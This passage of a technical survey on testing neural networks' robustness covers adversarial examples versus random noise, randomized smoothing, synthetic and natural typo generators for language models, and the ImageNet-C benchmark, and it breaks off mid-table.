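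The formula also predicted how coarsely one could round an image's pixel values before VGG-19 changed its answer. Three bits, or eight levels, were enough for most images. The predictions were less accurate for noise that affected only nearly white pixels. Across 30,000 photographs, VGG-19 mostly tolerated noise between 0.5√d and 2√d times as large as the smallest harmful change, but more in images with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels are often background, so this noise tends to miss the parts of the image that VGG-19 relies on. Their theory assumes that the noise has no such connection to the network.

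### What errors under noise imply

If the two distances have a fixed ratio, a tester can use one to estimate the other. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this to argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising, because the errors image classifiers make under random noise imply that other errors lie close by.

Take a linear classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. In the direction of the boundary, the noise is a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, it must be 2.33σ away. In general,

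D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate under noise and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. For 1%, that point is −2.33.

The full noise vector is much longer, about σ√d. A common input size for ImageNet networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 150,528 and a typical noise vector is about 388σ long. The nearest error is then 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. A person may find the noisy copy badly degraded but see no difference between the adversarial copy and the original.

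Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly. Cutting the rate by a factor of 10,000, from 1% to one in a million, roughly doubles the distance, to 4.75σ. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6, where pixel values run from 0 to 1), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 units away. No tester could confirm a rate that low by drawing noisy images and counting errors.

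To test whether neural networks follow the linear rule, researchers found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to what the rule predicted. The largest deviation came from a network with adversarial training, in which developers search for adversarial examples during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. That network's nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

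Individual images can depart from the rule. At σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The rule predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, 38% of noisy copies would fall beyond it. Either the network mislabelled far more than 0.1% of the noisy copies, or the boundary curves away from the photograph.

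The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If the error rate μ under noise is below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A model with a 1% error rate therefore has an error within 2.33σ of at least half of its noisy images. A flat boundary is the best case, because it puts the errors as far away as the theorem allows.

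The theorem applies to noisy images, but most people worry about clean ones. A model could fail only on the 1% of noisy images farthest from the original. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all noise vectors are between 386σ and 390σ long, so a typical noisy image would be within 1.7σ of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would be about 390σ from the nearest error. Real networks don't seem to behave like this, but the evidence comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

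### Training with noise

If the two kinds of error have a common cause, training against one should reduce the other. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with added Gaussian noise. Its accuracy under such noise, averaged over five strengths, rose from 40.3% to 67.5%, while its clean accuracy fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Noise training also made networks more robust to small changes chosen to cause errors, though less so than adversarial training did. Adversarial training also improved accuracy under random noise.

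Training with noise had limited benefits. A network trained and tested on small photographs with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 77.5% of new ones. Noise training and adversarial training also made networks less accurate under some other changes to the images. On versions of these photographs with severely reduced contrast, an ordinary network scored 85.7%, an adversarially trained one 55.3%, and one trained with moderate noise 19.4%.

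One adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small, deliberately chosen changes but did worse than an ordinary classifier under Gaussian noise, scoring 78.2% against 96.9%. The adversarially trained classifier appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases small changes but not large ones. Its decision boundary is therefore far from flat, so the linear rule fails.

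*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) later studied a controlled image task with almost unlimited training data. The network's ordinary errors were near the true border between classes, on images that people also find difficult, while its adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were near the true border. These results support the link between noise and adversarial errors, but they suggest that a network can have many adversarial errors that an ordinary test set would never reveal.

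### Turning a noise test into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing builds a second classifier from a network. A low error rate under noise can prove that this second classifier has no nearby errors, though it cannot prove the same about the original network. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the method. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible without further knowledge of the network.

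The smoothed classifier, g, takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network f on each copy, and gives the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. Then no change to the image shorter than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer of g. With two possible answers, this becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

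The proof for two possible answers works by finding the worst network consistent with the test result. Suppose f answers "panda" on 99% of noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. The shift causes the most errors if the 1% of errors all lie beyond a flat boundary directly in its path. That boundary is 2.33σ from the original image, so "panda" keeps its majority until the shift reaches 2.33σ. For any other arrangement of the errors, the shift needed to overturn the majority is at least as large.

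This is the same 2.33σ as in Ford and colleagues' linear case. They use a 1% error rate to limit how far away the nearest error can be, at least from typical noisy images, while Cohen and colleagues use it to guarantee a minimum distance, but only for g. If f is linear, g gives the same answers as f, and the distance is exact.

The guarantee applies only to the voting system, which runs the network many times for each image. Someone who measures 99% accuracy under noise and then releases f on its own has no guarantee. The tester also has to estimate pA from a limited number of draws and use a cautious lower bound. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can guarantee a distance of about 2.46σ with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies, this rises only to 3.81σ.

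On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results for the best noise level at each distance:

| Length of change | Correct on unchanged images | Guaranteed correct | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

A change of length 1 could move one pixel value from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each. At the first setting, a typical noise vector is about 97 units long, nearly 200 times the length of the changes the guarantee covers. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but also hides more of the image, so ordinary accuracy falls.

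*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this loss of accuracy as inherent in smoothing. It also notes that the usual Gaussian noise guarantees robustness only to input changes up to a certain length, not to other kinds of change such as rotation. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) still called randomized smoothing the state of the art for changes limited by length.

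### Random and chosen typos

This geometry doesn't carry over directly to text. A typo can't be divided into hundredths, so an attacker can't spread a tiny change across every letter. A 1% failure rate under single random typos shows only that some harmful typos exist. It doesn't imply that a smaller harmful change exists, since one typo is already the smallest change. For text, a rough equivalent of the gap seen in images is the number of random typos that do as much damage as one or two chosen ones.

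Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested BERT on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Each edit was a letter swap, deletion, insertion or keyboard slip inside a word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters and very common words unchanged. BERT classified 90.3% of the unedited reviews correctly, but only 45.8% after the most damaging single edit to each. They tried the possible edits until they found one that worked, so 45.8% is the true worst-case accuracy for single edits. Two chosen edits could reduce a classifier to random guessing.

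Random typos appear to be much less harmful. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier, random keyboard typos in 5% of characters lowered BERT's F1 score on film reviews by 0.07. That rate puts about five typos in a 100-character review, yet the loss was far smaller than from one chosen edit. The two experiments used different versions of the model and different measures, so the comparison is only approximate.

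The worst-case figure alone is a poor guide to the average. For at least 44.5% of the reviews, BERT's answer was right until some edit made it wrong. If each of these reviews had 200 possible edits, a random edit would lower accuracy by about 0.2 points if only one of the 200 was harmful, and by 44.5 points if all of them were.

A model that handles random typos better can also be easier to attack. Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier to guess the intended words, and tested several versions on text with one random error in almost every longer word. The most accurate version sent unfamiliar words to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary and got 6.9% of words wrong, while a version that replaced unfamiliar words with "a" got 10.6% wrong. Yet Jones and colleagues, who used this second version in their own tests, describe it as the most robust against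 typos chosen by an attacker.

Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which is the number of different outputs the recogniser produces across all possible typos, divided by the number of typos. When the recogniser turns many typos into "a", an attacker has fewer distinct inputs to try on the classifier. Sensitivity also explains why they found BERT, which reads pieces of words, easier to attack than models that read whole words. A whole-word model treats most misspellings as the same unknown word, whereas each typo can give BERT a different input.

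Jones and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom by allowing one typo in every word. The sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 versions, and a film review has about 10⁹⁷ on average. They tested BERT on six language tasks, with these average scores:

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a search for harmful typos | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | too many versions to compute |
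| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | too many versions to compute |
| BERT with the word recogniser | 78.2% | 35.3% | too many versions to compute |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The search tried only a handful of typos for each word, so the true worst-case accuracy of the first three systems could be even lower. The fourth system, described earlier, maps words and their typos to a small set of codes. It groups words that could turn into the same typo, as long as this doesn't merge too many common words. For most inputs, the typos produce fewer than nine different coded versions, so the researchers could check them all.

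The second row is the most relevant to noise testing. Jones and colleagues added four randomly mistyped copies of each example to the training data, but accuracy under attack rose by less than six points. On one task, which asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing, accuracy under attack fell from 10% to 1%. They don't report accuracy under random typos, so it is unclear how much the training helped with the errors it was meant for.

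### Whether to report the average or the worst

Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence against adversarial examples also report results under random noise and other ordinary image corruptions. Random tests take little computation, whereas finding the exact worst case is rarely feasible. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they made errors harder to find. Ford and colleagues tested these defences and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have exposed the problem. Testing on ordinary corruptions also revealed the loss of accuracy at low contrast, which a search for tiny changes would have missed.

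The average is also closer to what most users experience. Few people write a review with a typo in every word, and even fewer make the most harmful combination of typos out of 10⁹⁷. A developer who considers only the worst case may give up a lot of accuracy on ordinary text to protect against text that people rarely send.

The worst case matters when someone has a reason to look for it. Pruthi and colleagues point out that spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters while keeping their messages readable. A 0.1% failure rate under random typos offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. Cohen and colleagues wanted a proof of robustness because many defences that survived the known attacks later failed against stronger ones.

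The figures from Jones and colleagues give a rough idea of when protection is worth the loss of clean accuracy. Robust encodings lower clean accuracy by 10.1 points, from 86.2% to 76.1%, but raise accuracy under attack by at least 64.7 points, from 6.6% to 71.3%. If the remaining inputs contain no typos and all mistakes are equally harmful, the protected system makes fewer mistakes than plain BERT once attackers send more than about 13.5% of the inputs. This threshold would be lower if ordinary typos hurt plain BERT more than the protected system, or if successful attacks did more harm than other mistakes, as in a fraud filter.

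## Artificial typos against the errors people make, 2017 to 2026

Most people who misspell a word do so by accident. To predict how well a model will serve them, a tester needs artificial typos that lower the model's score about as much as real ones do. Errors generated by a program are called synthetic noise, and errors collected from people are called natural noise. A score on synthetic noise can be too high or too low, and synthetic scores can also rank models in the wrong order. The wrong order is the bigger problem for a developer choosing between two models, because a constant bias wouldn't change which one scores higher.

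### Translation systems and human errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested how well three translation systems of the time translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. They used four kinds of synthetic noise: swapping two adjacent letters inside each longer word, shuffling all the letters except the first and last, shuffling the whole word, and replacing one letter in every word with a neighbour on the keyboard.

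They had no copy of the talks with human errors, so they collected misspellings from elsewhere. The French errors came from Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia edits and language learners' texts, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced each word in the talks with a misspelling if they had collected one, which changed between 40% and 51% of the words in the test texts.

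All the systems translated badly under every kind of noise. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. A system called charCNN scored 42.5 on clean French, 8.3 with keyboard typos and 17.4 with human errors. The keyboard typos affected every word and the human errors fewer than half, so the difference doesn't show that human errors are milder.

The scores also show whether synthetic noise ranks systems correctly:

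| System | German, keyboard typos | German, human errors | Czech, keyboard typos | Czech, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 6.4 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| char2char | 3.0 | 12.7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Nematus | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

In German, the three systems rank in the same order on keyboard typos and on human errors. In Czech, the order reverses, so a developer who chose the system with the best keyboard-typo score would have chosen the worst one for human errors. Three systems are too few for a general rule, and Nematus, which did best on human errors in Czech, had an advantage because it also scored highest on clean text.

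Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. If two kinds of noise pose the same problem, learning to handle one should help with the other. These are the French results:

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Shuffled words and keyboard typos | 39.2 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
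| Shuffled words, keyboard typos and human errors | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on keyboard typos almost eliminated the damage from keyboard typos but didn't help with human errors. A tester who saw only the score of 38.9 would have thought that misspellings barely affected the system. Training on human errors did help with them, though the score of 36.0 may overstate the improvement, since the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list.

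To see what the synthetic noise had missed, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About a third reflected how a word sounds, and another third left out letters, such as "sebst" for "selbst". None of the four synthetic rules changes the number of letters in a word, so they cannot produce omissions. Running Google's spell checker before translation recovered only 4.7 of the 26.6 points that Google Translate lost on the French errors, and it made the Czech translation slightly worse.

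### Adding deletions and insertions

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, obtained a much better result on the same set of talks, with human errors from largely the same sources. In their training text, 60% of the words stayed clean. Another 10% each received a deletion, an insertion, a substitution or a swap of adjacent letters. The program picked letters at random, without a keyboard map, and drew new errors each time the model saw a sentence. Human errors appeared only in the test:

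| Source language | Words with human errors | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| French | 13.5% | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 6.1% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

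On the text with the most errors, the training recovered half of the lost points in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. It barely lowered scores on clean text.

Of the four error types, deletions helped the most. When the training text had only one type of error, in 10% of the words, deletions raised the score on the heaviest German noise by 4.9 points, insertions by 2.5 and swaps by 1.6, while substitutions lowered it by 0.5. Leaving deletions out of the full mixture lowered the score by 8.4 points, compared with 4.5 for insertions, 3.1 for substitutions and 0.3 for swaps, so substitutions helped only in combination with other errors. The full mixture also changed four times as many words as any single type, which may account for part of its advantage.

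Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions force a model to cope with letters at unexpected distances from each other. Belinkov and Bisk had used neither, although omissions made up a third of their German sample. The amount of noise may matter too. The German score on human errors rose slightly when Karpukhin and colleagues trained with swaps in 10% of the words, but fell slightly when Belinkov and Bisk trained with swaps in every longer word. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

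Karpukhin and colleagues' results show that random edits of the right types have something in common with human errors, which the 2017 results had put in doubt. But noise that works well for training may not work well for testing. They never scored their models on synthetic errors, so their results don't show how closely those scores would have matched the scores on natural errors.

The natural noise in both studies was also partly artificial. The misspellings were real, but a program chose where to put them and used rare misspellings of a word as often as common ones. The heaviest settings put errors in far more words than people usually misspell. On German text with human errors in 2.4% of words, training on synthetic errors raised scores by only 0.2 points, and on Czech text with errors in 1.6% of words, it lowered them by 0.1.

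Training on synthetic typos made no clear difference on Reddit posts, which contain their writers' own errors. The French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1, and the English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are a small part of what makes such posts unusual. The posts also contain new words, emoticons and deliberate short forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which a generator of single-letter errors won't produce.

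### Error rates from corrected writing

A generator can also take its settings from texts that teachers or other annotators have corrected. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) describes KaziText, a generator built from such texts in English, Czech, German and Russian. It covers eight types of errors: accents and other marks on letters, capitalization, spelling, word beginnings and endings, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common substitutions of words or phrases. For each group of writers, KaziText counts how often each error occurs and how much the error rate varies between sentences, then reproduces those frequencies in clean text.

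Native English students made errors in 4.7% of words and punctuation marks, people in discussions on Czech websites in 15.6%, and second-language learners of Czech in 22.1%. A test with a single error rate therefore can't represent all three groups.

Performance fell roughly in a straight line as the share of errors rose, and it fell in much the same way for groups of writers with different mixtures of errors. Náplava and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the types of error, but their results include exceptions. Putting all text in lower case lowered the score of a system that finds names by at least 32 points in English and Czech but only 9 in German, where ordinary nouns also have capitals. Removing all accent marks from informal Czech text lowered translation scores by about ten BLEU points. The conclusion also rests on comparisons between human mixtures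 of errors, so it doesn't establish that random letters would do the same damage as human errors at the same rate.

They also tested translation on 2,223 Czech sentences that users had typed into a translation website, errors included. Because they had corrected copies of the same sentences, they could measure what the errors cost:

| System | Original sentences | Corrected sentences |
|---|---|---|
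| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained with KaziText noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Grammar correction, then the clean-trained system | 44.1 | 50.4 |

The errors lowered the clean-trained system's score by 7.6 points, and training with generated noise recovered 3.7 of them. This is stronger evidence than either of the earlier translation studies, because people made these errors in their own sentences. The gain on real text is also clearer than the gain on Reddit posts, perhaps because KaziText imitates other errors besides misspelled words.

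### MulTypo, a generator based on keyboards

Most languages have keyboard layouts but no corrected essays. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (October 2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues used these layouts to build MulTypo, a typo generator for 12 languages.

The tester sets a typo rate, such as 10%. MulTypo multiplies this rate by the number of words to get the number of typos, then adds them one at a time.

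The program skips one-letter words and picks among the rest at random, weighting each by the square root of its length. A nine-letter word is therefore 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. If every letter had an equal chance, it would be 2.25 times as likely. After each typo, the program halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors out but still allows two in one word.

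Within the word, the first letter has a weight of 0 and the second 0.1, and the weights then rise linearly to 0.2 at the last letter. In a five-letter word, the chances of a typo falling on each letter are 0%, 17%, 22%, 28% and 33%. The first letter therefore never gets a typo, although the studies in Kukich's survey found up to 15% of human errors there.

The program then chooses among the four usual operations, with a probability of 15.25% for an insertion and 28.25% for each of the others. Substitutions and insertions use only the keys directly to the left and right on the same row, so on an English keyboard "a" can become only "s". The program transposes two letters only if a touch typist types them with different hands, on the theory that such errors occur when one hand gets ahead of the other. "The" can become "teh", but "great" can't become "graet", because the left hand types both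 "e" and "a".

MulTypo never changes numbers, whether in digits or in words such as "three" and "million". It also skips any word that contains one of these strings. Zhao and colleagues accept slightly less realistic noise so that altered quantities don't affect the scores.

MulTypo's rules imitate slips of the finger by people who know how to spell the word. Like any generator limited to neighbouring keys, they miss misspellings such as "seperate". They also cannot produce most of the sound-based errors that made up a third of Belinkov and Bisk's German sample.

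### Do the typos look natural?

Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge whether 30 sentences looked natural. Half had MulTypo errors, and half had errors from a naive generator that used the same four operations but didn't account for keyboard layout. The typo rates were 10%, 40% and 70%. On average, English speakers judged 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. German speakers judged 8.9 and 5.3 natural. The naive typos did better only in Arabic, by 6.6 to 6.0, which could be due to chance.

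The paper's text names seven languages that people judged and reports a significant advantage for MulTypo in six, but its results table covers 12 and shows an advantage in 11. The revision probably added the other five without updating the text. In three of those five (Armenian, Bengali and Georgian), at least half of the judges said they had only a basic command of the language, so their opinion of what looks natural is weaker evidence.

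The judges' instructions may also have favoured MulTypo. They defined natural typos as ones people might make on a physical keyboard and gave errors involving adjacent keys as an example. MulTypo produces such errors, while the naive generator mostly doesn't. The judges weren't shown any human typos, so the result shows that MulTypo's errors look more like keyboard slips than random edits do, but not that people would mistake them for real typos.

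### Results on 18 models

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. These were three sizes each of Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute's OLMo, before and after training to follow instructions. The tests covered logical inference, reading comprehension, exam questions, mathematics and translation. The researchers added typos to the text of each problem and to the worked examples before it, but not to the instructions.

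The drop in scores depended heavily on the task. At a 10% typo rate, Qwen's score on logical inference hardly changed, while its score on reading comprehension fell from just over 50 to about 45. Mathematics scores fell more, with the instruction-trained Gemma models averaging about 48 on clean problems and 33 at a 40% typo rate. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores, but neither that training nor adding more worked examples reduced the drops.

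Larger models usually lost less. At a 10% rate, the relative drop was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma and 3.7% for the largest, and 9.5% and 4.3% for the smallest and largest OLMo. Qwen didn't follow this pattern, with drops of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% for its three sizes.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that models cope best in languages that have plenty of training text and use the Latin alphabet. Gemma's results fit this conclusion. At a 10% rate it lost 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, while its English score rose by 2.0%. Qwen's results fit it only partly. It lost 17.5% in Bengali, but it lost more in English (5.6%) than in French, German or Russian.

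### Three generators, one model

Wikipedia's edit history can be used to check artificial keyboard typos against the errors people make. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched it for cases where an editor had replaced one word with another. They kept a pair if the words had an edit distance of one, had at least two characters each and contained no special characters. Their collection, WikiTypo, has 9,370 pairs for English and between 3,300 and 15,000 for each of five other languages.

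These pairs come from real edits but don't faithfully represent human typos. The distance measure doesn't count a transposition as one edit, so it excludes "teh" for "the", as well as any word with two errors. Writers also correct many slips before they save a page, which leaves the ones they didn't notice. An editor who changes one letter may also be changing the meaning. In an example from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues, the German "hören" (to hear) becomes "hörten" (heard), which is a valid word in the wrong form. Zhao and colleagues note that other pairs replace a word with one of a different meaning. In such cases the right answer may change too.

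Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters and report average losses of 2.3 to 4.3 points. These averages combine two kinds of noise, because WikiTypo contains few names and the task of finding names therefore used a program that imitates keyboard slips. On logical inference, where all the errors came from WikiTypo, the models lost 4.4 to 6.5 points. Every model had its largest loss in English, or tied for it, whereas Zhao and colleagues had ranked English among the most robust languages. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the number and kinds of errors in the English text, so the differences between languages partly reflect differences in the typos used.

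Zhao and colleagues compared the generators directly on a small Gemma model, gemma-3-4b-it. They took the average over English, German, French and Hindi:

| Test | Typo rate | Naive typos | Wikipedia edits | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
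| Reading comprehension | 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 |
| Logical inference | 40% | 48.8 | 50.2 | 49.3 |
| Logical inference | 70% | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.2 |

At a 40% typo rate, the same model gets 26.0% or 42.7% of the mathematics problems right, depending on which program generates the typos. With 250 problems in each of four languages, that gap is too large to be due to chance. MulTypo at 70% reduces accuracy less than either of the other generators does at 40%. A single figure for "typo robustness" therefore means little unless the reader knows which generator produced it.

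No simple conversion between the generators would work, because which one does more damage depends on the task. At 70%, the Wikipedia edits do more damage than naive typos in reading comprehension and logical inference, but less in mathematics. The choice of generator also matters more for some tasks than others. In a separate comparison on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, naive typos lowered scores in mathematics and reading comprehension significantly more than MulTypo did at every rate, but the two did not differ significantly in logical inference at any rate.

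Zhao and colleagues describe MulTypo's effect as generally between those of the other two, but in their figures it produces the highest score in 12 of 15 cases, covering five tests at three rates, and falls between the others in only two. They suggest that models handle MulTypo's typos better because they met similar human errors in training. MulTypo's protection of numbers is another possible explanation, at least for mathematics. If the naive generator can alter a quantity in a problem, some of its low score comes from changed problems rather than from models' difficulty with typos. Leaving the first letter intact may also make words easier to recognise.

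It is unclear which generator best matches the errors people make. WikiTypo could be too harsh because some of its typos change the meaning. But its list doesn't cover every word, so fewer words may have changed than the stated rate, which would make it look too mild. In the original WikiTypo tests, a setting of 20% changed only 9% to 15% of the words. MulTypo is probably too mild to represent users who make spelling mistakes as well as typing slips.

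These results also limit the conclusion of Náplava and colleagues that the amount of noise matters far more than its type. They compared mixtures of human errors on older systems, while Zhao and colleagues compared whole generators and found mathematics scores up to 26.8 points apart at the same nominal rate. A developer with access to users' messages would do better to measure the error rate in them, then run at least two generators at that rate to see how much the result depends on the generator.

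### Writing systems where the four operations don't fit

All of these generators assume that one keystroke produces one visible character, but Chinese is not usually typed that way. Most people type the sound of a word in Latin letters and pick the characters from a list, so they may mistype the sound or pick the wrong characters. Zhao and colleagues excluded Chinese for this reason. They also excluded touchscreens, where automatic correction changes which errors remain.

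Korean letters, called jamo, combine into square blocks that each represent a syllable. The block 감 ("gam") takes three keystrokes but counts as one character, so a program that deletes a visible character removes the whole syllable, as if the typist had missed three keys in a row. A real slip usually affects one letter inside the block. Missing the last key gives 가 ("ga"), another valid syllable, while typing the letters in the wrong order can break up the block and leave loose letters on the screen.

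In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Lee and Lee built a test around such errors. Four of its five error types occur inside a syllable: replacing a letter with a keyboard neighbour, dropping the final consonant, repeating a letter, and putting letters in the wrong order. The fifth removes spaces between words. They applied each type to 35,030 questions from Korean exams at five rates, from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or of the spaces, for the fifth type). This produced 875,750 altered questions. They left the answer options unchanged.

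They tested two sizes of LG's EXAONE, SK Telecom's A.X-3.1-Light, and a Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five rates:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Final consonant dropped | Letter repeated | Letters reordered | Spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 40.6 | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 46.9 |
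| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | 46.2 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 46.8 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 50.4 |

The largest drop at the highest rate was 10.0 points, for the larger EXAONE model. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The typos therefore removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. The larger EXAONE lost more than the smaller one when letters were out of order. Two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, also lost more from errors inside syllables than from missing spaces.

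Mathematics was again more sensitive. Neighbouring-key errors lowered Qwen's score on Korean mathematics problems from 34.0% to 26.6%, a relative drop of 22%, compared with 7% on the exam questions. The program's random choice of syllables made little difference. When Lee and Lee generated the exam questions again with two other random seeds, no model's average moved by more than 0.07 points.

Missing spaces did almost no harm, which Lee and Lee attribute to the way the models split Korean text into tokens. But the comparison is uneven because a question has fewer spaces than syllables, so the same percentage means fewer edits.

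As a check on their realism, the five error types were compared with 729,755 errors that Korean users had made by keyboard or voice, and they covered 96.2% of them. But the test gives equal weight to space errors and reordered letters, which made up 43.5% and 3.9% of the real keyboard errors. For the larger EXAONE model, the average loss across the five types is 3.1 points. Weighting each type by its share of real keyboard errors, with the same typos and answers, lowers the estimated loss by a quarter, to about 2.3 points. This is a rough adjustment, since some errors belong to more than one type and the rate for spaces has a different base.

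## From single studies to standard benchmarks, 2018 to 2026

Like most of the researchers described so far, Lee and Lee chose their own error types, rates and weights, so their scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. Everyone who uses a benchmark tests on the same kinds of noise and calculates the score in the same way. These choices still affect the result, but they are harder to notice because everyone shares them.

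### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C is the best-known noise benchmark for images. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of their 2019 paper. They altered the ImageNet validation photographs with 15 types of corruption. Three add noise to the pixels, four blur the image, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital distortions (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, giving 75 altered versions of the validation set.

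Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so error rates under different corruptions aren't directly comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For one type of corruption,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The sums are 220 and 350, so the corruption error is 63%. The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

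The choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do. Where AlexNet's average error is 50%, reducing a model's error by 10 points lowers its corruption error by 20 points. Where AlexNet's error is 90%, the same reduction lowers it by only 11. This can change which model ranks higher. For example, model P might have error rates of 40% under brightness changes and 60% in fog, while model Q has 50% and 48%. Q has the lower average error, 49% against 50%. But if AlexNet's error rates are 50% and 90%, P has the lower mCE, 73% against 77%.

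A second score, the relative mCE, measures how much worse a model gets. It subtracts the clean error rate from each error rate before dividing. If the model in the fog example has a clean error of 24%, and AlexNet has its actual 43.5%, the result is (220 − 120) / (350 − 217.5), or 75%. The two scores gave different pictures of progress:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
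| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
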